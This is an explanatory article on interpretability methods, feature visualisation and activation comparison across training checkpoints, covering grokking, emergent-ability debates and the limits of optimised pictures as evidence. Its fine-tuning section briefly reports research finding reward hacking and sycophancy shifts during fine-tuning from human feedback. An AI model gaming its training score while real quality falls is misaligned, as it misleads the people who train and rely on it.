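# Feature visualisation and before-and-after activation comparison for explaining learning transitions

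## What is a learning transition, and what would it take to explain one?

Feature visualisation and activation comparison are methods for finding out what a neural network learned during training. Researchers use them when a network gains a new ability and they want to explain the change in terms of the network's internals as well as its test scores. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's outputs.

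A small image classifier might receive a picture of a handwritten digit and output a probability for each of the ten digits. The network consists of layers of units. A unit is either a single neuron or, in the convolutional layers common in image networks, a single channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the picture. For a given picture, a neuron outputs one number, called its activation. A channel outputs a number at each position, and researchers often use the average or maximum of these as its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

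What a unit responds to depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that connect one layer to the next. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at each step to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Anyone who has the checkpoints can run the same picture through the network as it was at step 1,000 and at step 10,000.

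A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Suppose one unit in the classifier has a high activation whenever the digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do, and a low activation otherwise. That unit then represents the feature "closed loop". A network can also spread a feature over many units, so that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. In that case, a weighted combination of the units' activations goes up when the picture contains a loop, though you can learn little about the loop from any single unit.

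### Abrupt and staged transitions

A learning transition is a period of training during which a model's behaviour changes in kind, though there is no exact boundary for what counts as a change in kind. Few people would call it a transition if the classifier's accuracy rose slowly from 97% to 98%, but most would if it had always guessed between 4s and 9s and could now tell them apart.

The standard example of an abrupt learning transition is grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. It trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half to see whether it had found the rule. Accuracy on the training half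 came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

Power and colleagues left weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, out of that run to show how late generalisation can begin. Elsewhere they found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other adjustments. The delay also depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a task of composing permutations, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves tended to stay closer together. Delays can be much shorter than in Power and colleagues' run. In a modular addition experiment in *ExPLAIND*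 (2025), training accuracy was nearly perfect around step 800 and test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

Grokking depends on training settings and model size. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand tiny models and found that those with too little weight decay only memorise, those with more grok, and those with still more generalise straight away. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), fewer model sizes grok consistently as the modulus grows, and at moduli of 193, 197 and 199 no size in the sample showed a delay in all ten random seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices). Grokking can also occur outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

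Whether large language models grok is less clear, partly because pre-training, their long first stage of training on general text, has no clean split between seen and unseen examples of a task. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) instead splits items into proxy training and proxy validation sets based on the model's exposure to the training text. In models of 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy on five grammatical phenomena reached a high level on the proxy training items first, and on the proxy validation items later. These models are very small by current standards, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over directly to large-scale pre-training.

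Fine-tuning is the standard staged case. After a model's general training, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen body of data, for example to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests. They know when the change happened because they scheduled it, but they often don't know what else changed. Barez and colleagues describe work in which both intended and unintended shifts in traits such as sycophancy correlated with movement along particular directions in activation space. A stage can also contain several transitions. In another study they describe, researchers classified the changes between successive checkpoints of fine-tuning from human feedback and found failures that an average over checkpoints concealed. One of these was reward hacking, where the training score rises while quality as judged by human users falls.

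### Choosing the two checkpoints

For fine-tuning, the obvious models to compare are those from before and after the stage. Within a single training run, researchers first have to find the transition. The crudest way is to look at the loss curve, where a large enough transition appears as a bump, meaning a local peak in the curve's derivative. Most transitions are too small to produce one, so Barez and colleagues warn against reading a flat derivative as evidence that nothing happened.

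A metric for one capability is more precise. For the digit classifier, it might be the share of 4s that the network labels as 9s, measured at every checkpoint. A well-known example for language models is the in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th (a token is a word or part of a word). The subtraction removes much of the effect of the model's general competence and leaves the benefit it gets from a longer context. To choose such a metric, researchers must already suspect which capability to look for.

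Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, drop that requirement by starting from the losses on individual examples. They group together examples whose losses change at the same time, on the assumption that these examples depend on the same new skill. A single example may need several skills, however, so they also split each loss change by the direction in which the weights moved. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss on one example at a given checkpoint, and $s$ for the step that the weights take from there to the next checkpoint. To first order, the part of the loss change that belongs to direction $b$ is

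$$(b \cdot g)\,(b \cdot s),$$

the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance the weights travelled along $b$. (Their full method, POLCA, adds a term for curvature.) On a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by raw loss curves recovered which digit of the answer an example concerned. Grouping by the split curves also recovered the skill of carrying.

To date a breakthrough, they look for the point of greatest acceleration. For a score $f$ on example $x$, and a window of $\Delta$ steps, this is the step $t$ that maximises

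$$[f(x,t+\Delta)-f(x,t)]-[f(x,t)-f(x,t-\Delta)],$$

the gain over the next window minus the gain over the last one. (For a quantity that falls as the model improves, the onset is at the minimum instead.) The "before" checkpoint should then come from ahead of that step, and the "after" checkpoint from beyond the point where the curve levels off.

All of this requires checkpoints saved at the right moments. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) saved one about every 43 billion tokens, which was enough for their purposes. Checkpoints that far apart would have missed the entire formation of induction heads (attention components that continue repeated sequences), which took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers described it.

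### Is the jump real?

A sudden jump in a model's score may not mean that the model itself changed suddenly, so researchers should check this before looking for the feature behind the jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the output. They studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but the argument applies equally to jumps during training.

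Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the benchmark gives credit only if all $L$ tokens are right. If the errors are independent, accuracy is about $p^L$. With five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 17% to 59%. The score seems to rise suddenly even though the underlying skill improves steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalises the same effect for a hard pass mark, where the reported ability goes from 0 to 1 when a smoothly rising quantity crosses the threshold.

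The evidence for this is good. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also created a jump in a family of small convolutional digit classifiers, much like the one described above. The classifiers improved smoothly with size, but showed an "emergent" ability when a network scored only if it got every digit right in a set of up to five, especially when only a few sizes were tested. Measuring only a few checkpoints can likewise make smooth improvement during training look like a jump.

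They did not claim that real jumps never happen, and several later studies report changes that remain when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed at 25%, the level of random guessing, until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It was less obvious under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which had already been improving. But Du and colleagues point out that a model that gives all four options equal probability scores 0.75, and that their models did no better than this before the threshold. The results are convincing evidence of a threshold but weak evidence of a jump, because performance climbs gradually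 once the loss falls below 2.2.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing. The clusters appeared both with exact match and with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift together during training, and interprets this as a sign of genuine reorganisation. The joint shift makes a scoring artefact less likely, but word length and vocabulary are properties of the model's output, so they are weak evidence of which internal part reorganised.

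The way Schaeffer and colleagues counted is also open to objection. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), one of their tests required the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median gap between the scores of models next to each other in size. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of 8.5 and fail, although most people would call the last step a jump.

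Averaging per-example losses can hide real jumps, just as a harsh metric can create false ones, because the sum of many abrupt changes at different times is smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues found abrupt, interpretable changes in stretches where the overall loss curve was flat. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that which of the others reflect a change of mechanism is still an open question.

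The delay in grokking is not an artefact of scoring with a pass mark, because validation loss, a continuous measure, rose until about step 100,000 in Power and colleagues' experiment before beginning its second descent. The suddenness of grokking is more doubtful. Accuracy took several hundred thousand further steps to become nearly perfect, and this rise looks abrupt mainly on a logarithmic axis.

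### Why internals and behaviour change at different times

A real jump in behaviour can come from gradual changes inside a network. Pearce and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to follow weight by weight, which they trained on strings of thirty 1s and 0s to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. At first the network memorised its 1,200 training strings, using all thirty digits. Weight decay then gradually shrank the weights attached to the 27 irrelevant digits, and most weights moved smoothly between the two solutions. Test loss dropped sharply only when the last of the weights on irrelevant digits disappeared. The useful part of the network had been growing for some time, but the remains of the memorised solution were still causing errors on new strings.

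*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports the same ordering in modular addition, where the mechanism that solves the task forms well before test performance improves. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) each developed gradually but together produced an abrupt transition. A capability can also hold steady while the components that implement it change, so that a comparison finds plenty of internal change but no transition to explain.

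A "before" checkpoint taken just ahead of the jump in test accuracy may already contain most of the new mechanism. Comparing it with the "after" checkpoint would then show the removal of the old solution but miss the formation of the new one. It is safer to include some much earlier checkpoints and several in between.

### Four claims that an explanation may make

Suppose the digit classifier has stopped confusing 4s with 9s, and a researcher reports that this is because it learned to detect closed loops. That explanation contains four claims, which are easy to conflate but need separate evidence: the activations changed, the change concerns closed loops, the network had no closed-loop feature before, and the new feature caused the new behaviour.

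Researchers can test whether the activations changed by running the same pictures through both checkpoints and measuring the difference. A difference means little by itself, because the weights change at almost every training step and the activations will almost certainly change too. It should be compared with a baseline, such as the change over an equally long stretch of training in which behaviour stayed the same.

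To tie the change to closed loops, the researcher needs evidence about what the unit or direction responds to. Loops often occur with other properties, such as roundness and the amount of ink, so the researcher needs pictures that separate them, such as round shapes with a gap and closed angular shapes. It also helps to check that other features did not change just as much, because singling out loops is arbitrary if everything in the layer shifted.

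Showing that the feature was absent earlier is harder. The unit that detects loops at the end of training may not have detected them earlier, while a different unit, or a combination of several, already did. Barez and colleagues explain that representations at different checkpoints may occupy different bases, so a feature found at one has no automatic counterpart at another. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations) therefore performs worse when researchers move it from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers need to search the whole earlier layer, not just the same unit, with a method that has been shown to find such a feature where it exists. If they find it, the network may have learned to use an old feature rather than formed a new one.

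Only an intervention can show that the feature produced the behaviour. The usual one is ablation, removing or neutralising the feature in the finished network. If the classifier goes back to confusing 4s with 9s, it needs the feature at that checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues stress, this does not show that the formation of the feature caused the capability to develop. Showing that requires an intervention during training. For instance, researchers can train two continuations from the same early checkpoint, block the feature in one, and see whether the behaviour arrives late or not at all. In one such experiment, on language models that learn by filling in masked words, suppressing an attention structure that tracks syntax delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows it. Blocking a feature can also cause unrelated damage, so the comparison run should ideally suffer a similar amount.

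## What do pictures of a neuron's preferred input show before and after learning?

Researchers can find out what a unit responds to by using feature visualisation, which searches for an input that activates the unit strongly. For an image network, the result is a picture. To check a claim that a unit has learned to detect closed loops, a researcher can make a picture at each checkpoint and look for the point in training where the loops appear.

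### Making the picture

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone. Feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. For every pixel, the researcher calculates how much the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Starting from random noise, they move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, recalculate, and repeat. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on picture $x$ and $\eta$ is a small step size, each step is

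$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_k).$$

This procedure is called gradient ascent. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran a refined version of it for 2,560 steps per picture on GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1.

The researcher can maximise a neuron at one position, a whole channel, or a direction in activation space. Maximising a whole channel tends to fill the picture with repeats of one pattern. A direction can be maximised because a weighted combination of units has a gradient, just as a single unit does. For an output class, Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the raw score than by maximising the probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

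Plain gradient ascent produces a picture full of fine-grained noise. The unit responds strongly to the noise, but it doesn't show what the unit detects in photographs. Most possible grids of pixels look nothing like a photograph, and the network was never trained to respond sensibly to them. The noise patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they think an important part comes from layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

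The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for looking unnatural:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large when the picture is unlike a natural image, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. With $\lambda = 0$ the noise comes back, while a very large $\lambda$ gives a picture that satisfies the penalty but reveals little about the unit. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it is hard to write down an $R$ that matches the structure of natural images, so researchers rely on substitutes.

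One substitute is smoothness. $R$ can add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the researcher can blur the picture slightly at every step. Both suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges, which is a problem if the unit detects thin pen strokes. Another approach requires the picture to keep activating the unit when it moves. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This removes noise that activates the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place.

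Olah and colleagues also changed how the picture is stored. Any picture is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that carry broad shapes to fine ones that carry detail, and the optimiser can adjust the waves instead of the pixels. They scaled the waves so that coarse and fine ones had equal energy, and separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. This changes which good picture the search reaches, without changing which picture is best. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards natural-looking results.

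The recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues report that it fails on modern architectures however many transformations they add, because fine detail eventually floods the picture. Their alternative, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

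$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\,e^{i\varphi}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The penalty term disappears, since no choice of phases can give the picture too much fine detail overall. *VITAL* (2025) tackles the artefacts and repeated patterns of older methods by matching distributions, and reports more understandable pictures across modern architectures.

The strongest constraint is a generative prior. The researcher takes a second network, already trained to produce realistic images, and searches only among the images it can produce. The results can look like photographs. But a convincing face may come from the generator rather than the network under study, and Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two networks' contributions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the network under study has learned about faces.

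### Collecting real images instead

A simpler way to find a unit's preferred input is to run many real images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. This avoids the problem of noise, and the researcher can also look at images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all.

Real images contain many properties at once. If a neuron responds to handwritten zeros, for example, we can't tell from those images alone whether it responds to loops, roundness or ink. An optimised picture can help because the search adds only what raises the activation, so merely correlated properties are less likely to appear.

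Optimised pictures and real images that activate a unit work best as evidence when used together. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimised four pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. The real images broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

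Another neuron in the same network was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several apparently unrelated features, in this case cats, foxes and cars. A single optimised picture of it would probably show only one of them.

### One picture per checkpoint

To study learning, the researcher repeats the optimisation at each checkpoint with the same unit, penalty, transformations and number of steps, so that only the weights differ. It is best to use the same starting noise at each checkpoint too, and to repeat the series from several other starting points, because the optimiser can produce different pictures from the same weights. A difference between checkpoints is evidence that the unit has changed only if it is larger than the variation between repeats at one checkpoint.

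The optimiser always returns a picture, even for a unit that has random weights or barely responds to anything, so the researcher should record the activation each picture reaches. A polysemantic neuron may also produce a picture of a cat at the early checkpoint and a car at the late one, even though it responded to both throughout. Generating several deliberately varied pictures per checkpoint makes the researcher less likely to mistake this difference for a change in what the neuron responds to.

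If the pictures from before and after learning differ by more than chance would explain, the unit's responses have changed. A recognisable picture also gives some evidence of what changed. It may not describe how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, and researchers have tested directly whether such pictures do. Pictures of one unit are only weak evidence that the feature is new to the network, and no evidence that it caused the new behaviour.

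Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) gave an early example in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*. They trained a network on handwritten digits without labels, then fine-tuned it with labels to recognise them. They could display the first layer's weights directly as small images. For the second and third layers, they used activation maximisation, an early form of feature visualisation, to picture the same units before and after fine-tuning. Most random starting points led to nearly the same picture for a given unit, so differences between runs were a minor concern.

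The pictures changed little, even after 7.5 million updates. The first layer, whose units resembled stroke detectors, changed least, and the third, whose units resembled whole digits, changed more. The fine-tuned units also had little in common with those of a network that learned from labels alone. Erhan and colleagues took these results as consistent with their view that a network hardly leaves the region of weights where pre-training puts it. The before-and-after pictures would also fit any other account in which fine-tuning makes only small adjustments. Much of the support for their view comes from other experiments in the same paper, in which networks with and without pre-training stayed apart throughout training.

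### Features over a full training run

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, followed features through the training of an eight-layer classifier on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. They visualised a random selection of channels in each layer after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs, or passes through the training images.

They made their pictures from training images rather than by optimisation. For each channel and epoch, they found the training image that produced the strongest activation. They then set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels. The result resembles a piece of the original photograph in which the parts that excited the channel stand out. This can reveal what a set of real images has in common. For example, one channel in the fifth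 layer responded most strongly to patches that seemed unrelated, but the pictures highlighted the grass in their backgrounds.

The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that such networks need to train until they have fully converged. Comparing checkpoints from epochs 5 and 20 would therefore have missed most of the upper layers' development.

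The pictures for some channels changed abruptly from one epoch to the next, but this is poor evidence that the channels themselves did. As Zeiler and Fergus explain, the picture jumps when a different training image becomes the one that activates the channel most strongly. Suppose a channel's activation is 10.0 on a photograph of a wheel and 9.9 on one of a clock. If a small update swaps the order, the picture changes from a wheel to a clock, although the channel responds to both almost exactly as before. Optimised pictures can jump in the same way when two different patterns activate a unit about equally well.

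In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) measured what each unit detected instead of relying on a human viewer's judgement. They compared the regions of an image where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled as "car", "road" and so on, and gave the unit the label with the greatest overlap. In the last convolutional layer of a network learning to classify scenes, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear at about 10,000 training steps. One unit was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446. Two others first detected roads, then one switched to cars and the other to aeroplanes.

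Units in this layer showed no sign of passing through a stage as texture or material detectors before they came to detect objects. This negative result is useful because it would be easy to tell such a story from a few hand-picked units. But the method can only assign labels from a fixed list, and it misses features that a group of units represents jointly.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) found that the deeper layers of a small vision transformer stabilised earlier and more strongly than the shallow ones, which at first seems to contradict Zeiler and Fergus. They trained the network, which processes an image as a set of patches, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They tracked features rather than single units. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a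 few directions from a learned dictionary, and tracked each one by which images activated it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the studies measure stability differently. Järve and colleagues call a feature stable when it stays near one layer for most of the time that it is detectable, whereas Zeiler and Fergus judged when a channel's picture stopped changing. A feature can stay in its layer and still be short-lived. Järve and colleagues found that features from the middle and deep layers early in training tended not to last, which fits the older finding that upper layers take a long time to develop. The architectures also differ, and Järve and colleagues looked only at the one vector per layer that the transformer uses to summarise the image. They leave repeating the experiment with several random seeds to future work, so the order of stabilisation is not yet established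 as a general rule.

Their count of feature types is easier to compare with the earlier pictures. At epoch 1, 70 of the 825 features they extracted responded mainly to one class of object, compared with 461 of 1,406 by epoch 300.

### From objects to faces

*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (Szabó, Katona and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed before-and-after study with optimised pictures. Transfer learning here means fine-tuning a trained network on a new task. The team took an InceptionV1 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned separate copies on three new tasks. The main one used CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The other two used much smaller datasets, one covering 17 kinds of flower and the other 31 breeds of cat and dog. Fine-tuning could change every layer.

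They then made one picture for every channel in the network's 57 convolutional layers, before and after each transfer, using Olah and colleagues' software. With 7,280 channels and four versions of the network, this came to roughly 30,000 pictures, which they published so that others could check their observations. They also printed an unselected sample of the pictures from before and after the transfer to faces, showing the first four channels of every seventh layer.

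A further transfer to faces tested when the changes happened. It ran for 3,000 steps with only ten photographs per step, and pictures were made at steps 0, 10, 20, 30, 60, 150, 1,000 and 3,000. Several features characteristic of CelebA appeared after only 10 to 60 steps, or 100 to 600 photographs.

ImageNet contains human faces, but at a very different scale, and Szabó and colleagues found that higher-layer pictures from before the transfer rarely showed patterns like the face features that appeared afterwards. They consider this strong evidence that the network acquired these features during the transfer rather than already holding them in some latent form. The evidence counts against the simplest alternative, that single channels already preferred such faces, but it doesn't rule out that a combination of channels did. Ten steps is very little time to build a face detector from nothing,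 so the network may well have put existing parts to a new use.

ImageNet has many animal faces at about the right scale, and detectors for parts of those faces often turned into detectors for human facial features with only subtle adjustments. Zhou and colleagues saw similar reuse when they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes. Of 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same label. Of the 117 that changed, only 8 had no clear similarity in shape, texture, colour or object type between their old and new labels. One unit went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and along the way its best label was "white" and then "crystalline". A before-and-after pair of pictures, such as the dog and the waterfall, can therefore exaggerate how much a unit changed.

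In the lower layers of Szabó and colleagues' network, the channels' preferred patterns rarely changed except in colour. In higher layers, the changes were subtle at first and then increasingly obvious. This broadly agrees with what Erhan and colleagues saw in a very different network. The patterns in Szabó and colleagues' pictures repeated with periods of 4 to about 120 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide, and each channel's period tended to stay the same through the transfer.

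After training on the small flower and animal sets, the pictures for many higher-level channels were impossible to tell apart. Szabó and colleagues suggest that a small dataset does not push a network to learn diverse features. They acknowledge that the optimiser might cause the similarity, but think it is too common and consistent for that to be the explanation.

For the top layer of the face network they also tried a generative prior, StyleGAN2, a network that produces realistic faces. If $G(c)$ is the face that it produces from a list of numbers $c$, and $\bar{c}$ is the list for a typical face, they searched for

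$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c}\,\bigl[a(G(c)) - \lambda\lVert c-\bar{c}\rVert^{2}\bigr].$$

The penalty pulls the result towards a typical face, and smaller values of $\lambda$ gave something closer to a caricature. The realistic face and the ordinary optimised picture often seemed to show the same nonexistent person, which is reassuring because the ordinary picture was made without StyleGAN2. But comparing the two also exposed errors. The face's apparent gender could persist across many runs and still be an artefact of the optimisation, because repeating the runs reduces the effect of unlucky starting noise but does not remove a bias in the method.

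Szabó and colleagues acknowledge that the main risk of their approach is that "the human brain is prone to making up stories where information is ambiguous." They tried to limit this risk by favouring unambiguous observations that someone could later measure, and by never assuming that a picture shows a channel's only function. They also state that claims about neural networks need quantitative analysis as well as visual inspection. Their finding about spatial scale would be straightforward to measure, while a judgement such as "this looks like a face detector" is much more likely to be a made-up story.

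The study provides little evidence about behaviour. Szabó and colleagues report accuracy for the finished networks but not for the early steps at which the face features appeared, so readers cannot check whether the network became better at recognising facial attributes at the same time. They also reversed the sign of one channel's largest weights, one after another. Most reversals made no meaningful difference to the picture, but a few changed it a lot. This identifies weights that the picture depends on, but it does not show whether the network needs the channel, because they did not measure accuracy after the reversals.

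### A million pictures

Inspecting 30,000 pictures by eye is already a lot of work. Kuntala, Ponce and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale*, built a faster system that optimises pictures for many units in parallel. They produced over one million pictures, enough to follow features across training and compare whole populations of units.

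Kuntala and colleagues trained a convolutional network from scratch with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each photograph and trains the network to recognise that they belong together. The alterations often include colour jittering, which changes the colours at random. The researchers trained with and without it. With jittering, the high-level features kept diversifying throughout training. Without it, the low-level features were more diverse but the high-level ones developed less.

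A plausible reason is that two pieces of the same photograph usually have similar colours. If the colours are left unchanged, a network can match many pairs by colour alone and has less need to recognise objects. The pictures are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

Kuntala and colleagues changed one part of training, colour jittering, and looked at the effect on the features, which makes their design stronger than a comparison of two checkpoints from one run. Their results support the claim that colour jittering affects which features a network develops. They do not show that any of those features gives the network a particular ability, because the experiment varied the training images and not the features themselves.

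*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) comes closer to answering that last question. It uses ten images per neuron to place neurons from different models and stages of training in one shared space, so researchers can measure a change in what a neuron represents as movement in that space. It then evaluates how much these changes matter for the network's class predictions, which a picture cannot show.

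## How far can those pictures be trusted as evidence of change?

Pictures of a unit from before and after a learning transition can mislead a researcher about whether the unit changed. They can differ even though the unit responds to photographs almost exactly as it did before, or look the same even though its responses have changed.

### False changes and hidden changes

The random start is the simplest cause of a false change. Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak in the unit's activation, not necessarily the highest, and the starting noise determines which peak it reaches. Zeiler and Fergus criticised optimised pictures partly because they need careful initialisation. If a unit has two peaks of similar height and the researcher makes only one picture per checkpoint, the unit may seem to switch patterns by chance. The random start can also hide a real change, because a unit that has gained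 a second peak may keep producing the old picture if the search starts near the old peak.

The optimiser's settings can have a similar effect. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Don't trust your eyes* that there is no principled way to choose the number of steps. A researcher might therefore stop when the picture looks best, but doing this separately at each checkpoint can create a difference through the choice of stopping point alone. Fixing the number of steps prevents this, but the same number may bring the optimisation closer to its maximum at one checkpoint than at another. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had the same problem when comparing nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They stopped each optimisation according to the relative activation it had reached, so that the pictures activated their units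 to a comparable degree. Researchers comparing checkpoints could do the same to check the results from a fixed number of steps.

If a unit has several preferred inputs, its picture can show a cat at one checkpoint and a car at the next even though the unit has not changed, as the previous section explained. Pictures can also hide a change. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the concern that pictures of extremes miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation. Suppose a unit in the digit classifier has an activation of 10 for thick vertical strokes at both checkpoints, while its activation for closed loops rises from 0 to 7. A picture of the input that activates it most will show a stroke both times, although the unit now responds strongly to loops.

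A series of top-activating photographs can also jump from one checkpoint to the next, as Zeiler and Fergus found. They showed the nine strongest activations for each channel of their finished network, but only the strongest when they followed channels through training. Showing nine at every checkpoint would make the jumps less misleading, because a new top photograph would usually just reorder the set. It would not reveal a change in how the channel responds to the thousands of photographs below the top nine.

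### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

Geirhos and colleagues proved by construction that a unit's picture can be made independent of its behaviour on natural images. They then tested whether ordinary, unmodified networks have a related problem.

They used Inception-V1, the network for which Olah and colleagues developed their recipe, and made pictures for units in its last layer. Each of these units stands for one class, so we know what it should respond to. If a picture made for the "cat" unit captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

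Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. In each layer, they measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two inputs put the layer's activations in nearly the same order. They compared pictures with photographs of the same class, and used pairs of photographs to set the ends of the scale. If $\rho_{\text{pic}}$ is the average correlation between a picture and photographs of its class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of one class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, the normalised score is

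$$\frac{\rho_{\text{pic}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would. For example, if the picture's correlation with photographs of its class were 0.23, the correlation among those photographs were 0.5, and their correlation with photographs of something else were 0.2, the score would be 0.1.

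The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can have strange colours and textures and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects. The rise near the end is only mildly reassuring, because the optimiser was maximising a unit in the last layer, which would tend to push the layers just below it towards the right pattern regardless of how the signal reached them.

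To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the photographs that set the ends of the scale with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but lowers the accuracy of standard models by roughly 10–15%, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Even in these collections, two photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than the optimised pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary shift in the type of photograph is therefore not enough to explain the result.

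The result matters for checkpoint comparisons because an optimised picture may depend on parts of the network that photographs hardly use. If training alters those parts, the picture can change while the unit's response to photographs stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues did not compare checkpoints, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens. They also tested only one network, one visualisation method and units that stand for a whole class. Researchers could run the check at both checkpoints. For a unit in a hidden layer, they could replace the class photographs with the photographs that activate that unit most.

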